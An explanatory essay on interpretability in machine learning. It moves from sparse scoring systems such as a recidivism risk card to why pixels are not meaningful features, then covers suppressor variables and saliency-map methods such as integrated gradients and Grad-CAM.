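# Interpretability in computer vision and other domains where individual features are not meaningful

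## Scoring models and the meaning of interpretability

Machine learning fits a formula, called a model, to past examples to make predictions about new ones. Interpretability is, loosely, how well a person can understand how the model gets from its inputs to its answer. The subject has a long history in medicine, credit and criminal justice, where a doctor or a judge has to act on the answer and may have to defend it. Many of its settled ideas come from those fields and are based on the assumption that each input is already meaningful, like an age, a blood pressure or a count of arrests. Photographs, sound recordings and DNA sequences are not made up of inputs like these. Starting with a model that almost everyone agrees is interpretable helps show what is lost without such inputs.

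### A model that fits on a card

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a five-line scoring model that estimates the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years.

| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| 2. Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| 3. Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
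| 4. Age at release 18 to 24 | +1 |
| 5. Age at release 40 or over | −1 |

The user adds up the points and looks up the risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with three earlier arrests, one of them for violating a local ordinance, gets one point each on lines 1, 3 and 4 and none on line 2. His score is 3 and his risk is 88.1%. If he had left at 30, his score would be 2 and his risk 73.1%; at 45, his risk would be 50%. Anyone can redo these sums and catch a mistyped entry. They can also see that the score leaves out the seriousness of the latest offence, so a judge who thinks it matters knows that she has to allow for it herself.

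The second table follows from a single formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − 1)))

For a score of 3, the risk is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 1/1.135 = 0.881. For a score of 1, the exponent is zero and the risk is one half. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.72, regardless of which line it comes from or what else is true of the person. The −1 in the formula is the intercept, which is the same for everyone.

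Such a card is called a scoring system, which is a linear model with few terms and small whole-number weights. Rudin traces the type to a 1928 parole model by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. That model gave points for being a "recent immigrant", which shows that a fully readable model can still be objectionable. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) notes that expert panels have drawn up many scoring systems by hand, without using data. The paper is part of a continuing effort to have an algorithm choose the points instead.

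### Where the points come from

An algorithm, RiskSLIM, found the five lines above. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe how it works and print the same card. Their data cover 22,530 released prisoners, of whom police arrested 59.0% again, with 48 candidate features for each. Write s for a person's score including the intercept, and y for the outcome, +1 for a new arrest and −1 for none. RiskSLIM looks for the whole-number points that minimise

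(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y·s)) + C₀ × (number of non-zero points)

where the sum runs over all n people in the data and the intercept does not count towards the penalty.

The first part is the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. For the 22-year-old, s is 3 − 1 = 2. His case adds log(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.13, to the sum if police arrest him again, and log(1 + exp(2)), about 2.13, if they don't. The second part is a penalty for each feature on the card, and C₀ is how much fit the designer will give up to remove one feature. Ustun and Rudin allowed points from −5 to 5 and at most five features in their experiments, and the cap on features let them set C₀ close to zero.

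This search is hard because, with exactly five features out of 48, there are about 170 billion ways to assign the points, even before choosing an intercept. To avoid trying them all, RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with a set of straight-line underestimates, splits the space of possible cards into regions, and discards any region where even the underestimate is worse than the best card so far. It also reports how far the best card could still be from the true optimum. For the prisoner data, that gap was 3.9% with a 20-minute limit. If a card performs badly and the gap is small, the designer knows that the restrictions caused the poor performance, not the search.

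The traditional shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its coefficients. Ustun and Rudin tried several versions, including one that gives every selected feature plus or minus one point. It ranked the prisoners about as well as RiskSLIM did, but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with roughly 2 for RiskSLIM. The ranking is only moderately accurate. A prisoner whom police arrested again has a higher score than one whom they did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can be easy to read without being accurate, and researchers have long disputed whether improving one means sacrificing the other.

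The method is also fairly stable, at least with enough data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) applied it to records from Kentucky, fitting the model five times on different portions of the data. For two-year drug and violent reoffending, all five fits gave the same card. SLIM, a similar, older method, predicts a yes or no instead of a risk. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) used it on the same kind of question.

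### Tabular and raw data

The card is readable partly because its arithmetic is simple, and partly because someone had already summarized each prisoner's past in entries such as "age at release" before the model was fitted. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between tabular and raw data, which they treat as extremes. In tabular data, every feature is a category or number that is meaningful by itself, such as age, sex or the number of past strokes. Raw data includes images, sound files and text, where they consider a single pixel, bit or word to be of no use alone, though this is less true of words than of pixels. Most methods predict about equally well on tabular data, while neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data. What counts as interpretable also differs between the two.

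Whether individual features are meaningful, though, depends more on how the data are recorded than on the subject. One of Ustun and Rudin's scorecards estimates the risk of breast cancer and was fitted to 961 mammogram cases. A mass with an irregular shape adds one point, and so does an age of 60 or over. An oval shape or an obscured margin subtracts one point each, and a circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin subtracts two. A woman of 65 with an irregular mass whose margin is neither obscured nor circumscribed scores 2, which means a risk of 88.1%. A woman of 50 with an oval, circumscribed mass scores −3, which means a risk of 4.7%.

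This scoring system is about an image but uses no pixels. A radiologist looked at the X-ray and recorded the shape and margin, and the card does not show how she judged them. Similarly, a seizure score that Ustun and Rudin built with Massachusetts General Hospital adds points for patterns that neurologists train extensively to recognise in recordings of brain waves. When a network replaces both the radiologist and the card, the step from X-ray to "irregular shape" also needs explaining, if the network has any such step.

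The network instead computes a long chain of sums. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, is a list of 150,528 brightness values, three per pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small window, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights, adds them up and turns negative totals into zero. The results are called activations, and each set of weights produces its own grid of them. The next layer does the same to those grids, so the receptive field of an activation, the region of the image that can influence it, grows from layer to layer. ResNet-50, a common backbone, ends with a coarse grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 activations at each. The network averages these over the grid, multiplies the 2,048 averages by one set of weights per class, adds up the results for each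 class and predicts the class with the largest total. Training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps that reduce the loss on labelled images.

That last step is the same kind of sum as on the card, with 2,048 terms instead of five. But the terms are internal features that no one chose or named.

### Definitions

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as the ability to explain or "to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers a scorecard, but it would also cover many pictures and sentences about a neural network. It makes a human the judge without specifying what the terms are, and most of the disagreement about interpretability for images is over those terms.

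Zachary Lipton is more specific in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He separates several properties that people call interpretability, and two of them matter most here. A model has simulatability if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Experimenters have since measured this as how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. A model has decomposability if each input, weight and calculation makes sense separately, which Lipton notes requires understandable inputs. The recidivism card has both properties, but a linear model with one weight for each of 150,528 brightness values has neither. It has too many weights for a person to work through in reasonable time. More time would not make it decomposable, because a weight on the blue value of one pixel has no meaning in terms of tumours or birds.

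Sparsity, the use of few non-zero terms, helps keep a model short. Rudin argues for it by citing the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. Even for tabular data, sparsity isn't the only consideration. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people resist representations that seem too simple for a complex matter. They drop sparsity as a general criterion for photographs, asking whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

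Their own definition therefore avoids naming any one property. An interpretable model, on their account, obeys a set of constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In mathematical form, one chooses the model f from some family so as to minimise

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

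where zᵢ is the i-th training example and C sets the exchange rate between fit and interpretability. RiskSLIM is one case of this: the loss is logistic, the penalty counts features, and the constraint is that points be small whole numbers. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, the penalty can be the number of end points. For an image classifier one might require the network to compare parts of the picture with stored examples, or to keep different kinds of information apart inside it.

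This is arguably more a template than a definition, because someone has to choose the penalty and the formula doesn't show whether they chose well. Rudin and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a solution will not necessarily be interpretable enough to use, and that the right measure may emerge only after several rounds with experts in the field. The penalty is fairly easy to choose for tabular data, where counting features is a decent first guess, but there is no such default for raw data.

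### Inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A constraint of this kind acts during training, so the explanation is part of the model's own computation. The card is the clearest example, because the points that a judge reads are the same points used to calculate the risk. Rudin calls such models "inherently interpretable". The alternative is to train a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and then use a separate method to explain it post hoc.

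Rudin argues that post hoc explanations are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that is still needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the model computes. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary recidivism score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fitted model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Outsiders cannot check whether COMPAS uses race while its formula is secret.

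The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A partial explanation, such as "the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime", could be exactly right even though it is incomplete. Rudin answers that explanations often leave out so much that they no longer make sense. That seems right for some methods, but it has to be checked for each one.

Others object from the opposite side. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that inherently interpretable models cannot solve many real problems, and it cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* questions whether interpretable models explain themselves even where they work. It argues that a reason read off such a model by eye can include irrelevant facts, and that finding a reason with nothing superfluous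 takes computation. Suppose a court treats anyone who scores 2 or more on the recidivism card as high risk. The 22-year-old has three points, but his age and arrest count are enough to make him high risk whatever the ordinance line says, so a reason that cites all three includes more than it needs. His arrest count and the ordinance arrest would also be enough, but only together with the fact that he is under 40. A patient reader can work this out on paper for a card with five lines. The objection is a fair warning about longer models, but it hardly makes the card as difficult to interpret as a network.

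Much of the work on images uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked the visible body parts in each photograph, such as the beak, crown and tail, and recorded which of 312 attributes the bird showed, such as a hooked bill. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether a network that classifies the species correctly relied on the right part of the bird, or on a property that a birdwatcher would recognise.

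## What makes a feature meaningful, and why pixels fall short

A scoring system with five lines is easy to read, so one might expect an image classifier that uses only five pixels to be easy to read too. Hardly anyone accepts this, and the reason comes down to a short argument:

1. A person can read a sparse model because each of its inputs means something by itself.
2. A pixel position in a photograph refers to no fixed thing. Position (112, 80) may fall on an eye in one picture and on a branch in the next.
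3. A model that uses only a few pixels is therefore short without being readable.
4. So a definition of interpretability for images needs some other unit, such as a region, a stored example or a named attribute.

The argument mostly holds for ordinary photographs. But it depends on the word "means", which covers several different properties.

### Conditions for a meaningful feature

Rudin refers to "naturally meaningful features". A feature can be meaningful in at least four ways, and it can be meaningful in some but not others.

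A feature may be meaningful because people can name it. Lipton notes that some models lack decomposability because their features are anonymous or heavily engineered. A feature may also refer to the same thing in every case, so that its weight can express a single claim. It may be informative by itself, as Rudin and colleagues expect of tabular features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021; XAI means explainable AI) defines this precisely as statistical dependence between the feature and the outcome, so that learning the feature's value changes the probabilities of the outcome. Finally, it may be possible to vary the feature while the others stay fixed. People assume this when they read the weight on prior arrests as the effect of one more arrest, all else being equal.

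The table applies these conditions to a prisoner's age, the brightness of one pixel, the word "cold" in a doctor's notes, and the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which is a simple texture statistic.

| Condition | Age at release | One pixel | The word "cold" | Texture statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can name it | Yes | Only by its position | Yes | Roughly, as "busy" or "smooth" |
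| It refers to the same thing in every case | Yes | No | Not always: an illness or a temperature | The same calculation, but on feathers, grass or a fence |
| It informs by itself | Yes | Barely | Often | Often |
| It can vary while the rest stays fixed | Within limits | Yes on a computer, rarely in real photographs | Within limits | Not if the pixels are features too |

Age meets the conditions best, though not perfectly, since a man of 19 cannot have a twenty-year criminal record. Even the recidivism card breaks the last condition, because anyone with five or more prior arrests also has two or more. A reader who knows what the card's lines mean easily allows for this.

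Pixels give an odd result on the last condition, that a feature can be changed with all else being equal. Software can change one pixel and leave the other 50,175 alone, whereas a prisoner's age is harder to change in isolation. But the result is a photograph with a speck on it, which a camera would almost never take, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to brighten and darken together.

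Lipton writes that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, so their features are at least intuitively meaningful, while linear models often need hand-engineered features to compete. This is a fair point about his example, clinical records over time, because a doctor understands a raw blood pressure reading better than a statistic computed from fifty of them. It doesn't apply to pixels, which are raw but not individually meaningful.

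### A shift of one pixel

Suppose a row of six pixels crosses the barred tail of a bird, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

40, 200, 40, 200, 40, 200

Suppose also that in every training photograph a dark bar happened to fall on the first pixel. An algorithm that looks for a sparse model might then find the rule "the tail is barred if pixel 2 minus pixel 1 is above 100". Here the difference is 200 − 40 = 160, and the rule gives the right answer. Now the photographer moves the camera very slightly, and the picture shifts one pixel to the right:

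200, 40, 200, 40, 200, 40

The difference is now 40 − 200 = −160, so the rule gives the wrong answer, even though the bird is the same and a person would struggle to tell the photographs apart. It is as if the columns on the recidivism card shifted, so that the box for age sometimes contained the number of arrests.

The shift does not change the texture statistic. All five neighbouring pairs differ by 160 in both rows, so the average is 160 in both. Of the numbers in this example, this one has the best claim to the name "barring", although an image of a picket fence could have the same value.

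Real photographs vary far more than this, because birds can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. A convolutional network handles this variation partly through a sliding window that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The design therefore already relies on patterns rather than single pixel positions.

### Aligned images

In some image collections, though, a pixel position refers to something fairly stable. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit is scaled to a common size and centred in a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. A linear model for this collection has 784 weights per digit, one for each pixel. If you arrange the weights for "0" in the same grid and colour them by sign, you see a ring of positive weights around a negative centre. The picture shows that ink in the ring raises the model's score for "0" and ink in the middle lowers it.

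A pixel can have meaning when its position corresponds to roughly the same thing in every image. In MNIST, whose images were aligned in advance, the centre pixel means roughly "the inside of the digit". Pixel positions in passport photographs and brain scans fitted to a standard template are less consistent in meaning than those in MNIST, but more consistent than those in pictures of birds.

The digits also show that making a model sparser can make it harder to read. People recognise the ring because they see hundreds of weights at once, and if a designer kept only the five largest, the ring would disappear. The model lacks simulatability, because hardly anyone could work through 784 multiplications in their head, but people can still learn something about how it works from the picture of its weights. Features with names also don't always predict better. A small decision tree that uses a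 digit's width, average brightness and number of corners can be less accurate than a tree of the same size that uses single pixels.

### Weights on brain recordings

Unlike a pixel in a photograph, an electrode on the scalp has a label and stays in the same place throughout the recording. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that the weights of a linear model can still mislead.

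In their simplest example, channel 1 picks up a brain signal s along with a stronger disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance. If s is 0 or 1 and d is 2 or 5, the possible readings are:

| Signal s | Disturbance d | Channel 1 (s + d) | Channel 2 (d) | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
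| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If all four cases are equally common, channel 2 alone carries no information about the signal, because it reads 2 or 5 equally often whether or not the signal is present. Channel 1 alone is unreliable, since it can read 5 without the signal and 3 with it. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly. The best linear model therefore gives the channels weights of +1 and −1, and someone who took large weights as evidence of brain activity would infer as much activity at channel 2 as at channel 1. Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor. It isn't associated with the outcome, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from a variable that is.

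A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two conditions that the model has to tell apart have average readings of +1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and zero for both on channel 2. The noise has a variance of 1.02 on channel 1 and 0.15 on channel 2. Its covariance is −0.30, which means that channel 2 tends to read low when noise pushes channel 1 up. The best estimate of the noise on channel 1 is then −0.30/0.15 = −2 times the reading on channel 2. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels as much of the noise as possible, and the variance falls from 1.02 to

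1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The correlation with the true condition rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Channel 2 by itself has a correlation of only 0.04, yet its weight is twice that of channel 1.

Haufe and colleagues fix this by replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output, here x₁ + 2x₂. For channel 1, this is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, where 3.27 is the channel's total variance including the difference between the conditions (1.02 + 1.5²). For channel 2, it is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. These covariances, which they call an activation pattern, correctly locate the signal on channel 1 alone. One can interpret the original weights this way only if the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true in real brain recordings.

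They then simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal was present in the two left-hand corners and the disturbance in the two upper ones. Ordinary logistic regression produced weights whose correlation with the true map of the signal was only 0.44. A penalty that made the weights sparse raised this to 0.65, and one that shrank the weights without making them sparse raised it to 0.76. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. All the models, including the sparse one, put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was disturbance but no signal. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could damage the wrong area and miss the target.

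The correction applies only to linear models, and the pattern's accuracy depends on how well the model estimates the signal. Still, the example shows that a feature can have a name and a fixed reference and still have a weight with no obvious meaning.

### Clear names and unclear meanings

The same thing happens with ordinary tabular data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

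G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes regardless of what they eat. The best formula for predicting diabetes follows from these numbers:

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7

The points on a scorecard add up to log-odds, which are then converted into a risk. This model has only two features, both with plain names. For a glucose reading of 125, it gives a risk of 99.8% for a patient who ate nothing and far below 1% for one who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. The second patient's risk is lower because a big breakfast is another reason for the high reading, but a careless reader would conclude that the breakfast protects against diabetes.

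Shapley values, a popular way of scoring features, have the same problem. They average how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to each possible set of the others, and by this measure a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's corrected version gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally do not provide.

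A feature's weight can also depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination partly acts as a proxy for them. He also describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. This was accurate because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have been dangerous. A borrower can improve her debt ratio, an input to credit scores, without becoming more able to repay, by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same.

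*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about. A model might use age to predict a disease, for instance, only because normal blood pressure depends on age, even if the disease does not. In a similar example about hiring, interviewers rate men five points too high, so the best model of job performance subtracts five points for men. Its weight on sex removes the interviewers' bias, though someone might accuse the model of adding one. The paper accepts that sparse models leave fewer features to investigate, but a feature they keep can still be a suppressor, which, like age in the first example, helps only by correcting for another feature.

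This is a serious objection to how people use scorecards, but a weaker one to calling them interpretable. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, and in that sense the diabetes formula is exactly correct. The model does subtract 0.16 for each unit of carbohydrate, and a doctor can work out why because she knows how breakfast affects blood sugar. If the formula listed two pixels instead, she would have no such knowledge and could neither explain the negative weight nor object to it.

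Photographs can contain suppressors as well. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) adds background areas that reflect the lighting. To decide whether a bird's breast is grey or white, a model might subtract the brightness of the sky from the brightness of the breast. The sky would then affect the model's answer as much as the breast does, even though it doesn't differ between species. Deleting the sky would make the predictions worse, so a deletion test would also rate it as important. Keeping only the features with the highest importance scores doesn't generally help either, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). The 2026 paper examines whitening as a remedy, which first transforms the features into uncorrelated ones. But each new feature can mix many pixels,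 so it no longer refers to the brightness at one place.

One could instead insist that every feature be informative by itself, which would rule out suppressors. That would be too strict. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the outcome is positive if two hidden numbers, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign, and negative otherwise. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a disturbance. The best classifier takes the sign of

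(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

With s₁ = 1, s₂ = −2 and d = 3, the inputs are 4, −5 and 3. The product is 1 × (−2) = −2, so the outcome is negative. Only x₃ is a suppressor, but none of the three inputs is informative alone, so the stricter rule would exclude them all. Pixels are often uninformative alone too. Whether a tail is barred, for example, depends on the difference between neighbouring pixels, and the brightness of either one may carry no information about this.

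### Patterns that nobody can see

Photographs can also contain information that has no name. Suppose pictures of two species differ only by a faint, fixed pattern, in which each of a photograph's 150,528 brightness values is, on average, one unit higher or lower in one species than in the other. The values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. A classifier that used a single value would do barely better than chance, with an accuracy of about 50.4%, and the best one with five values would reach only about 50.9%.

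A classifier that added up all the values with the right signs would make fewer than one error in 10,000 photographs, because the averages for the two species would be 150,528 units apart, while the standard deviation of the sum would be only 50 × √150,528, or about 19,400. Nobody could see the pattern it relied on, and adding that pattern to a picture of the other species would reverse the classifier's answer without visibly changing the picture.

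Researchers call a pattern like this a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label but a tiny change to the image can reverse the pattern. The term is a little confusing, since the pattern combines very many inputs. The example is also exaggerated, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs do not vary independently.

Real networks have a weakness of this kind. Lipton cites a 2013 finding that convolutional networks misclassify images after changes too small for people to notice. He adds that this is not overfitting in the usual sense, because the networks do well on new, unaltered images. Both results would be expected if the networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label. They don't prove it, though, because a network could also behave erratically on altered images without having learned anything useful from such patterns.

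If networks do rely on patterns that people cannot perceive, changing the unit of explanation will not be enough. An explanation in terms of beaks and feathers would leave out part of what the network computes, and a complete explanation would have to describe those patterns. The designer would have to prevent the network from using them, which might reduce its accuracy.

### Definitions that change with the domain

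If photographs need different units from prison records, interpretability may not have a single definition. Rudin says that an all-purpose definition cannot exist. But a definition that changes with the domain might exclude nothing, because someone with an unreadable model could claim that their domain has different standards.

Lipton had raised a similar worry. He observed that papers often call their models interpretable without saying what they mean, so either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined. He thought it was ill-defined and that claims about interpretability therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". He argued that authors should state which definition they are using and, if they offer a post hoc explanation, state its purpose and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

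Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability*. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) summarise her view that it is a mistake to look for definitions at all, because doing so reduces every problem with opaque models to making them more transparent, when there are other solutions. A hospital that worries about errors could, for instance, test a model on its own patients instead of trying to understand it. Erasmus and colleagues find the claim about other solutions compelling, but they don't think it follows that people should stop defining the term, particularly while so many authors use "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" interchangeably.

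Rudin and colleagues answer the demand for a single definition of interpretability by noting that measures of predictive performance also differ by domain. Researchers choose between accuracy, precision, several measures of ranking and many others, depending on the problem, without concluding that "performance" is meaningless. Rudin and colleagues add that a measure of interpretability doesn't have to be the best possible one to be worth including, as long as it helps with the problem.

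This is a good answer to the complaint about variety, but not a complete one. A performance measure compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so people who disagree about whether to use accuracy or precision will still calculate the same value for each. The number of non-zero weights in a model is just as exact, but it doesn't show whether having fewer of them helps people understand the model.

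It may be better to keep the test the same across domains and change only the units. Some existing definitions already allow this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify what a model does by looking at its structure. Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting something as turning one explanation of it into another that is easier to understand, whatever the subject. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote starts from purposes instead, arguing that opacity in a medical model is a problem insofar as it could undermine the model's reliability in new settings or the decisions clinicians make with its help.

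A classifier that uses only five pixels is a useful test for any such definition. Someone who had the five brightness values could predict its output on paper, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense. But she could not audit it, because she could not judge from a position such as (112, 80) whether relying on that pixel is reasonable. She could modify the weights, but only by trial and error. A definition that required all three abilities would exclude this model and still let radiologists and birdwatchers choose the units in which they can audit a model.

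## Maps of important pixels and altered images

Explanations of image classifiers most often point to regions of the image. A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each pixel or region supposedly matters to the model's output. For example, it might highlight the part of a photograph that supposedly led the network to answer "husky". Formally, a saliency method takes a model and an image made up of d numbers and returns d numbers, one for each number in the image. Most such methods are post hoc and need no retraining, so anyone with access to a trained network can apply them, which probably explains much of their popularity.

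The points on a scoring card are part of the model's own sum, but the values on a map usually have to be calculated afterwards, and there are many ways to do this.

### Three ways to draw a map

The simplest method uses the gradient. Let S be the total that the network computes for one class, such as "husky". The map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which S would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The software runs the image forward through the network to get S, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule, as in training, until it reaches the pixels. For a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so the gradient map for "0" in the digit classifier is the ring that its weights form. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) traces saliency maps back to this method and notes that its raw output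 is often noisy.

Besides being noisy, gradient maps can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that equals a single input x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the output is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the map would show that x does not matter.

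Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline, a second image that stands for the absence of any content. For photographs this is usually a black image. The software blends the baseline gradually into the photograph, computes the gradient for each blend, averages these gradients, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline:

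IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, x the photograph, x′ the baseline, and α the share of the photograph in the blend. In the example, the blends run from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the values on the map add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, between 20 and 300 blends are enough.

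Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first input, because it is the smaller one throughout. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs could change, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

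Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop before they reach the pixels. They use the last convolutional layer, whose activations still have positions but respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the activation of the k-th internal feature at grid position (i, j), and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each internal feature by averaging its gradient over the grid:

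αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids of activations with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the result to the size of the photograph. For ResNet-50, the map has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A map this coarse can mark the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, but it can't show why the network answered "tiger cat" rather than "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a sharper map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass. The combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

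Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by drawing a box around the largest bright area of each map and comparing it with the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. Both rates include the 30.4% of photographs that the network misclassified. They also reported that the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But an accurate box is not evidence that a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may have contributed to the network's answer. If it did, a faithful map should highlight the leaf, which would count as an error in the box test.

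### What to put in place of a pixel

A clerk can leave a line on the recidivism card blank. A prisoner with no entry for age gets the same points for it as someone aged 25 to 39, so the blank is not neutral, but a judge can see this and decide whether it is fair. In a photograph, every pixel has a value, so software can "remove" a pixel only by replacing its value with another. Black, grey and blur are all things that a camera can record.

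A small linear model shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose it scores a picture as "crow" from the brightness of the wing, a, and of the sky, b, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

score = 2 − 2a + b

For a black wing against a white sky, the score is 3. Integrated gradients divides the credit as follows:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Credit to the wing | Credit to the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
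| Black | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two credits in each row correctly add up to 3 minus the baseline's score. But with a black baseline, the crow's black wing gets no credit, although it has the larger weight. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero, however much the model depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) stresses that each baseline carries its own assumptions about what it means for something to be missing.

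Deletion tests, which cover part of an image and record how the answer changes, have the same difficulty. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that blacking out pixels can itself bias the result. In one example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), random regions were removed from a photograph of a flatworm, and the network answered "crossword puzzle", a reasonable answer for a picture full of blank squares. The fall in the "flatworm" score would therefore partly reflect the effect of the squares, and not just the importance of the regions they covered.

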